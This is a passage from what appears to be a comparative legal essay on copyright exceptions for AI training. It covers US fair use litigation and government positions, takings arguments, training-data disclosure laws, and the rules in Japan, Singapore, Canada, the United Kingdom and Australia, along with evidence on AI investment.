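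The Lisbon start-up that ignored a newspaper's opt-out would have a reasonable chance of winning in an American court, because its tool does not replace the newspaper or reduce its licence sales. The opt-out would matter much less than in Portugal. Judge Sidney Stein, who hears the cases against OpenAI in New York, compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, and held that ignoring it does not break the law against circumventing technical protection. Canadian news publishers still included a circumvention claim in a lawsuit against Anthropic in October 2026.

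### Where the cases stand in late 2026

The Third Circuit's judgment in *Ross* binds federal courts only in its own region, which excludes California and New York. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed the main differences from the lawsuits over chatbots: Ross's system did not generate text, it was trained on legal summaries with little creativity, and it competed directly with the source.

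Lobby groups disagree about how much the ruling will matter. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, thinks generative AI companies should be worried. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a group that favours wide access to knowledge, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Mills reads the judgment as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Most chatbot companies would lose under that rule, because a licensing market for news clearly exists. But Brinsa attributes the court's finding on market harm to Ross's building a substitute for Westlaw. This narrower reading fits the opinion's summary, in which the court relied on direct competition and similarity of purpose.

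The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* asked Judge Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal. They pointed out that judges had already disagreed on the issue, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In New York, the cases against OpenAI are nearing the stage at which Judge Stein can decide fair use without a trial. He could become the first judge to apply the fourth factor to a chatbot and a newspaper that sells training licences.

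### Two positions in Washington

The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, published a report on AI training in May 2025. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026), its main conclusion is that training is not automatically fair use and that each case requires weighing all four factors. The Office thought that commercial training to produce competing content went beyond established fair use, especially where the developer had obtained the works illegally. It accepted dilution as a harm but acknowledged that the issue was new. It also advised the government to let licensing markets develop without intervening for now. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office the day after the report was published.

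In a statement to Stein's court on 1 September 2026, the Justice Department took a very different position. It argued that training language models on written works is highly transformative, and that judges should assess it separately from a model's later output. It rejected dilution, arguing that a new novel in the same genre does not infringe anybody's copyright. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports the department's claim that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes its warning that only the largest companies could afford the fees.

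That last concern is reasonable, but it does not have to lead to free training. Open Future has a similar concern about individual licences but proposes a levy.

The copyright scholar Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, agrees with most of the statement. He would have put more emphasis on scale, because licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does for music, but not for the billions a leading model would need. He also notes that the judge is free to ignore the statement. Chhabria's comments on dilution, which the department attacked, are not binding either, because Chhabria decided the case on other grounds.

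Other parts of the government may not share the department's view. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the filing surprised key agencies. Four weeks later, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, which had cited the statement in its defence.

The European Commission could not settle the matter by taking a position in court either. But American judges can give the economic arguments more weight than European judges can, because public benefit is already relevant to fair use. A European judge may use such arguments only to interpret an exception that the legislature has adopted, or to decide whether that exception is proportionate.

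### Could a training exception be a taking?

If Congress ended the litigation with a statute that let anyone train AI on any lawfully acquired work without paying, authors could not argue that the Progress Clause forbids it. They could try the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

The Supreme Court treats copyright as property for some purposes. In *Allen v Cooper* (2020), a videographer had spent years filming the wreck of Blackbeard's flagship, and North Carolina put some of his footage online without permission. The Court accepted that a state can unconstitutionally deprive an owner of property by intentionally infringing a copyright and offering no adequate remedy. The videographer still lost, because states are generally immune from damages claims. Congress had tried to remove this immunity for copyright, but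 had found too few cases of intentional infringement by states to justify removing it for all infringement claims.

The Texas Supreme Court considered the Fifth Amendment more directly in *Jim Olive Photography v University of Houston System* (2021). Olive had photographed the Houston skyline from a helicopter, and the university used the picture on its website for several years without paying. The court held that infringement by the state is not automatically a taking, because Olive could still use and license the photograph. The US Supreme Court told the Texas court to reconsider in light of *Cedar Point*, which held that a rule letting union organisers enter private farms was a taking. The Texas court reached the same result in 2022.

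The European Court of Human Rights found a violation on rather similar facts in *Balan v Moldova*, which concerned a photograph used on identity cards. Moldovan law helped Balan by supporting his claim for payment, but the courts also applied different tests. The Texas judges asked whether the state had taken the copyright and held that it had not, while the Strasbourg judges could find an unjustified interference with property even though Balan still owned the whole copyright.

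Authors' best argument against the imagined statute rests on *Cedar Point*. Congress would be giving developers access to authors' works, much as California gave organisers access to farms. But an organiser occupies part of the farm, whereas a developer's copy leaves the author's own copies untouched. Courts would probably use the test for regulation instead, which considers the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the measure.

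Most authors would fail that test because they can still sell their books. A newspaper with valuable training licences has a better case. The government would answer that the newspaper sold those licences while courts were still deciding whether training required them. If the courts had already found such training to be fair use, the statute would take nothing. Authors in the EU have a statutory right to opt out, so their loss would be easier to show if the legislature removed that right.

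The remedy also differs. If an American court found that a copyright exception for AI training was a taking, it would normally order the government to pay compensation and leave the statute in force. The Court of Justice would have to declare an EU exception invalid if no interpretation could reconcile it with Article 17(2).

Foreign rightholders might also be able to bring claims under investment treaties, many of which count intellectual property as an investment (Lentner 2025, *Generative AI and Copyright in the EU and the US*). A foreign company could claim that a state's permissive rules on AI training amount to indirect expropriation. Nobody has tested this, though Lentner thinks some claims could succeed.

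The other route is the World Trade Organization, which only governments can use. In 2000 it ruled that an American exception letting many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying failed the three-step test. The United States paid $3.3 million to settle three years of European losses and kept the exception. Treaties can make a broad exception more expensive, but they do not stop Congress from adopting one.

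### Finding out what a developer used

No federal statute requires AI developers to disclose their training data, but a California law, Assembly Bill 2013, has required some disclosure since January 2026. Kochetkov (2025) explains in *Who Owns the Knowledge?* that developers must post a "high-level summary" of the data behind generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022 and available to the public in California. The law exempts systems for security, aviation and defence. It gives authors no right to refuse the use of their work or to be paid for it.

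The summary must state, among other things, where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted works. A developer can answer the second question with just "yes", so a novelist will usually learn less from this summary than from the EU's training-content summary, which must name large public datasets and many websites.

President Trump ordered federal officials in December 2025 to work against state AI laws, which he described as a patchwork that holds back American companies. The order does not itself repeal California's statute. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California the same month, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

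A constitutional claim to protect trade secrets has a firmer basis in the US than under Article 17(2) of the Charter. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government's use and disclosure of its safety data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, but it found a taking only for data that the company had submitted while a statute promised confidentiality. A developer that trains a model after a disclosure law takes effect can expect its property claim to fail, as the broadcaster Sky's did before the Court of Justice in *Sky Österreich*. Even so, the constitutional guarantee of property may help an American AI company keep its data secret more than it helps an American novelist keep her books out of that data.

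The novelist's main advantage is discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A plaintiff needs only a plausible claim to reach this stage. The lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta showed which pirate libraries the companies had used and what their employees had written about using them. Judges usually protect trade secrets by letting only lawyers and experts see sensitive files.

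Judges can also press a company that discloses too little. Meta identified among its training data only nine magazine issues from a seventeen-year period. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, a California judge told its lawyers that this seemed "rather fanciful".

A single author could rarely afford discovery, and much of what it uncovers stays confidential. But American lawyers often sue on behalf of thousands of authors and take a share of any settlement instead of a fee. Few European authors have a comparable option. Electron Libre's *The myth of a more protective European copyright is crumbling* suggests that EU law could protect authors less than American law if American courts narrow fair use and the EU does not improve authors' access to evidence. That is plausible for a novelist whose books were registered in Washington and copied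 from a pirate site. The illustrator whose clients published her drawings on open websites would probably do no better in America, where she would have no opt-out and would still have to prove that imitations of her style had harmed the market for her drawings.

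## Japan, Singapore, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia

The United States differs from the EU in too many ways for one comparison to isolate the effect of giving intellectual property constitutional status. Japan, Singapore, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia together make a better test because they differ both in how strongly they guarantee property rights and in how broadly they permit AI training. If a constitutional right to property made legislatures protect authors against AI developers, the countries with such a right should have narrower copyright exceptions for AI training.

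### Japan

Under Article 29 of Japan's constitution, the right to property is inviolable, but the legislature may define property rights in line with the public welfare, and the state must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Judges have occasionally enforced the article, as in 1987, when the Supreme Court struck down a forestry law that stopped co-owners with half a forest or less from demanding its division.

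Japan has one of the world's broadest copyright exceptions for AI training. Its Copyright Act aims to contribute to the development of culture by protecting authors, with regard for the fair use of their works. Since 2019, Article 30-4 has let anyone, including companies, use a work as far as necessary if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Data analysis is one of the listed examples. The reasoning is that people pay for a novel to read it, so a computer that extracts statistics from it does not take what the novelist sells. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, notes that rightholders cannot opt out.

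The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. This wording echoes the last part of the three-step test. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers the Act, issued guidance in 2024. Its main example of such prejudice is copying, without paying, a database that the owner sells for data analysis, because this deprives the owner of a sale. A robots.txt file does not remove the exception, but a developer who bypasses one may lose the exception if the circumstances suggest that the owner plans to sell the site's content as a dataset.

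The enjoyment test restricts generative AI too. Under the guidance, a developer who trains a model on one illustrator's drawings so that it will reproduce her creative expression loses the exception, because enjoyment is one of the purposes. A developer who wants the model to imitate only her style generally keeps it. The guidance does not bind the courts. Three of Japan's largest newspapers, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, sued the AI search company Perplexity in August 2025, but those cases mainly concern the retrieval of articles to answer questions.

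### Singapore

Singapore has no constitutional right to property. When it left Malaysia in 1965, it dropped the property guarantee in the Malaysian constitution, which would have made it harder for the government to acquire land for housing and industry.

Singapore's judges describe copyright as a balance between rewarding authors and serving the public. In a 2010 case about an online service that recorded television programmes at viewers' request, the Court of Appeal found the statute unclear and decided for the service, partly because the public benefited from the technology.

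Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for computational data analysis, including for commercial purposes. The Act defines this analysis to include using works as examples to improve a computer program, such as one that learns to recognise images. The developer needs lawful access to the works, so it may not bypass a paywall, and it generally may not use copies it knows are pirated. It may share its copies only so that others can verify the results or collaborate on research.

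Another section voids any contract term that excludes or restricts this right. A newspaper in Singapore can put its archive behind a paywall, but it cannot enforce a subscription term that forbids analysing the articles. In the EU, a newspaper could enforce that term against a company but not against a university.

The statute gives image recognition as its example, which leaves some doubt about whether the exception covers generative models. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training Done for “Research” and “Learning”*, concludes that no exception or open-ended defence she examined fully covers unlicensed training. The UK government's economic impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses Singapore's rule as its model of a broad exception.

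### Canada

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms of 1982 leaves out property, partly because provincial governments feared losing control over land and natural resources. An older federal statute mentions property, but in *Authorson* (2003) the Supreme Court let Parliament extinguish disabled veterans' claims to interest on money that the government had held for them. The court accepted that Parliament may take property without compensation if it makes its intention clear. A Canadian author would therefore have almost no constitutional argument against a law that let AI companies train on their work without paying.

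The Supreme Court has also been unusually friendly to users. In *Théberge* (2002), it described copyright as a balance between encouraging and spreading works and justly rewarding their creators. In *CCH* (2004), legal publishers sued a law library that photocopied judgments and articles for lawyers. The Court found for the library and called fair dealing, the Canadian defence for purposes such as research and private study, a "user's right" that judges must not read narrowly. It also held that lawyers' work for paying clients counts as research under the defence.

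Canada still has no copyright exception for text and data mining. A submission to a parliamentary committee, *Addressing Opportunities, Risks, and Regulation of AI in Canada's Strategic Industries*, argues that it hardly needs one, because the Court's reading of fair dealing probably makes most mining lawful. This is plausible for a hospital that mines medical journals, but less certain for a company that copies millions of novels to sell a chatbot, because the dealing must also be fair, and judges consider how much the defendant copied and how the copying affects the work. Canadian courts may soon have to decide, as the Quebec collecting society Copibec (2026) lists class actions against Anthropic and Meta.

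Politically, Canada is moving away from a mining exception. In April 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee recommended that developers obtain creators' prior consent for training and disclose their sources. It asked the government to protect artists' "property rights", although the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms contains none. Geist objects that requiring consent would be stricter than EU law, which only lets creators opt out despite the EU's reputation for protecting them. In May, the collecting societies Access Copyright and Copibec (2026) asked the government not to introduce any mining exception. The government has neither adopted the committee's recommendation nor ruled out an exception.

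### The United Kingdom

The EU Charter stopped applying in British law at the end of 2020, but the United Kingdom is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions. British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, but they cannot strike it down. If a copyright exception for AI training took away an author's right to refuse the use of her work, she could win such a declaration, and later a judgment from the European Court of Human Rights, while the exception stayed in force.

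A 2015 UK case shows the difference from EU law. Ministers had introduced an exception that let people copy music they had bought, without compensation for musicians. Mr Justice Green quashed it after finding that the ministers lacked evidence for their view that the harm was minimal. He could do so because ministers had made the exception by regulation and EU law required fair compensation for more than minimal harm. If Parliament itself passed an exception today that allowed AI training without compensation, no British judge could quash it.

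The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces copyright to the Statute of Anne of 1710, which was meant to encourage "learned men" to write "useful books". It describes modern copyright as a balance between creators' rights and the public benefit of exchanging information. Current UK law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. When Parliament adopted that rule in 2014, the InfoSoc Directive limited research exceptions to non-commercial purposes, so Parliament could not easily have gone further.

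UK governments have since tried twice to widen the exception. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office announced an exception for text and data mining for any purpose, but the plan failed the following year for lack of support, as Rosati recounts. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4 of the CDSM Directive. Most of the 11,520 responses came from rightholders and the creative industries, and most respondents rejected the proposal. Some AI companies also disliked it, because other countries offered them more freedom.

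In March 2026 the UK government dropped the opt-out proposal as its preferred option without choosing another. It still wants more evidence before it legislates. Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for compulsory disclosure of training data, but in August the government promised only to examine best practice. In a letter dated 13 October, *AI and copyright* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons culture committee asked which minister is now responsible. Getty's case against Stability AI reached the Court of Appeal in November, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

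### Australia

Australia's constitution has no general right to property, but it allows the federal parliament to acquire property only "on just terms", which normally means compensation. An author could argue that a copyright exception allowing free AI training gives her property to AI companies.

The High Court considered a similar argument in *Australian Tape Manufacturers* (1993). Parliament had let people tape records at home and made sellers of blank tapes pay a royalty to the music industry. The majority held that reducing an owner's rights is an acquisition only if somebody also gains an interest in property, and letting the public copy records gave nobody such an interest. The scheme still failed, because the judges considered the royalty a tax and Parliament had not followed the constitutional rules for tax laws. On this reasoning, an Australian parliament could probably let developers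 train AI on protected works for free more easily than it could impose a badly drafted levy. An author challenging free training would have to show that developers who copy her novel gain something like property, not merely a freedom that everyone now has.

Australia's High Court has described the purpose of copyright as a balance between a just reward for authors and a public domain from which others can create new works. Australian law allows fair dealing for listed purposes, including research or study, but has no exception for text and data mining. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had argued that such an exception would support research and innovation, according to *Copyright and AI* by the law firm MinterEllison.

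In October 2025 the Australian Attorney-General's Department ruled out the exception, to support the creative industries and give creators certainty. The government repeated this position in a later policy document. *Creators first* (2025), by the law firm Mallesons, reports that a reference group of interested organisations is examining paid collective licensing instead. Australia's constitution comes closest of the five to requiring payment, but it probably does not require the government to rule out the exception.

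### Why the rules differ

The table compares the five countries. One column shows what would happen to the Lisbon start-up that ignored a newspaper's opt-out if it had copied the newspaper's open website in each country instead.

| Country | Constitutional protection of property | Rule on commercial training | The start-up's copying | Reform in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Strong on paper: just compensation for takings | Lawful if not for enjoyment of the work and not unreasonably prejudicial | Probably lawful | Broad exception in force since 2019; guidance from 2024 |
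| Singapore | None | Lawful with lawful access; contracts cannot exclude it | Probably lawful | Broad exception in force since 2021 |
| Canada | None in the Charter | No specific exception; fair dealing may cover some of it | Unclear | Committee wants opt-in consent; government undecided |
| United Kingdom | Convention right, which Parliament can override | Needs a licence unless another exception applies | Probably infringing | Opt-out exception no longer preferred; no replacement |
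| Australia | Just terms for acquisitions | Needs a licence unless another exception applies | Probably infringing | Exception ruled out; paid licensing under study |

Whether a country's constitution protects property is a poor predictor of whether its copyright law has an exception that covers AI training. Japan's constitution protects property and Singapore's does not, yet their exceptions are similar. Canada has no constitutional obstacle to an exception but has not adopted one. Five countries are too few to prove that property guarantees have no effect, but Japan's guarantee plainly did not stop it from adopting an exception. The stated purposes of copyright also explain little, since all five countries describe them in similar terms.

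The size of the creative industries might matter more, because governments have a reason not to upset a large industry. The UK government values Britain's creative industries at £146 billion a year and its AI sector at £12 billion, although £62 billion of the first figure is software and computer services, which includes AI companies. But Japan adopted Article 30-4 even though its publishers, animation studios and game companies are also among the world's largest.

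Treaties don't explain well why the five countries' copyright exceptions differ, because all five accept the Berne Convention and the three-step test. Treaties may explain why the exceptions have limits, such as Japan's proviso. EU law explains why Britain's 2014 exception excludes commercial mining, but not why Britain has kept that restriction since leaving the EU.

Legal tradition partly explains these differences. Britain, Canada and Australia all have fair dealing, a defence for listed purposes that descends from British legislation, so commercial text and data mining there usually requires a new statute or a broad judicial interpretation of the defence. Singapore inherited the same law but replaced it with an open-ended defence modelled on American fair use. Japan's copyright law draws on the author-centred tradition of continental Europe, which would suggest a narrower exception than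 the one it has.

Lobbying and timing together seem to best explain why Japan and Singapore have commercial text and data mining exceptions and the other three countries do not. Japan passed its exception in 2018 and Singapore in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave most authors a reason to worry about data mining. None of the five has adopted a commercial exception since. In Australia, Limelight's *Australian Government rules out Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for AI* names the Tech Council and the Business Council among the losers, while the music rights organisation APRA AMCOS celebrated. Canadian publishers and cultural groups now cite Australia's decision when they ask their government for the same promise, as CFJC Today reports. Timing cannot fully explain the difference, though, because Canada and Australia could also have legislated before 2022 and did not.

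### Copyright and AI investment

Supporters of broad exceptions argue that countries without them are at a disadvantage. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, published an article blaming EU copyright law for "data scarcity" and pointing to an investment gap. In 2024, private investors put more than €101 billion into AI in the United States and €18 billion in Europe. For generative AI, the figures were €27 billion and €1.3 billion. The article condenses a paper by Guinea, Pandya and Sharma (2026), *The copyright trap*.

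These figures show a gap but not its cause. American companies also have more venture capital, a larger home market and most of the biggest cloud providers. The legal difference in 2024 was also smaller than the argument implies. EU legislation permitted commercial text and data mining unless rightsholders opted out, while no American court had yet decided whether training a chatbot was fair use. *Avoiding a European AI Dark Age*, also published by the think tank CEPA, praises the EU exception's "success" and warns against narrowing it, which is hard to reconcile with blaming the present rules for the gap.

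Britain fits the theory poorly. It has no copyright exception for commercial text and data mining, yet the UK government calls it the world's third-largest destination for AI investment, ahead of Japan and Singapore. Its share of notable AI models fell from about 11 per cent in 2010–14 to none in 2025, even though its law on text and data mining became slightly more permissive over the same period. The government also mentions computing capacity and energy costs as possible causes.

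CEPA also compares the creative industries with the sectors that need AI, such as finance, cars and pharmaceuticals. Those sectors are more than nine times larger, so if poor AI adoption reduced their output by 1 per cent, the creative industries would have to grow by more than 9 per cent to make up the loss. But the 1 per cent is an assumption, and the argument also needs an estimate of how much of any loss comes from copyright. In the British survey data, only about 1 per cent of businesses reported that copyright risks were preventing or delaying their adoption of AI.

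The better evidence comes from studies that compare many countries. In *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, the economist Christian Peukert reports that research output, patents and new ventures grow about 0.5 per cent faster in countries with mining exceptions or similar rules. These studies control for factors such as population, prosperity and research spending, but he warns that it is difficult to separate the effect of copyright from other influences. A government that wants a technology industry may adopt an exception, fund laboratories and try to attract investors at the same time. The causation may also run the other way, if countries with strong technology companies pass the laws those companies want.

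Interest groups have paid for much of the other research. Google and the trade association CCIA Europe commissioned Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation*, which estimates the value of the EU exception. On the other side, the Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies' economic modelling defective* (2026) publicises a critique that blames shortages of skills, computing power, energy and land instead. The Copyright Agency also has an interest, since it collects fees for Australian rightholders.

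A study that followed investment before and after a change in the law would be more convincing. Germany implemented the CDSM Directive in 2021 and Poland only in 2024. If the mining exception attracts investment, the investment gap between German and Polish AI companies should have widened faster in those three years than before. The effect should be strongest for companies that train on web text and weak for those that use their own factory or sensor data. Researchers would also need to know where the companies train, because a Polish start-up could copy its training data on servers in Germany.

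Even a proven effect on investment would not settle what the law should be. Christian Peukert recommends replacing consent with compulsory payment, with an independent authority setting the rate. In his model, exceptions that require no payment give developers access to existing works but remove the incentive to create the new works that keep AI useful. He ranks an exception with an opt-out, the EU's present system, as the worst option because it shrinks the available data without paying anyone.
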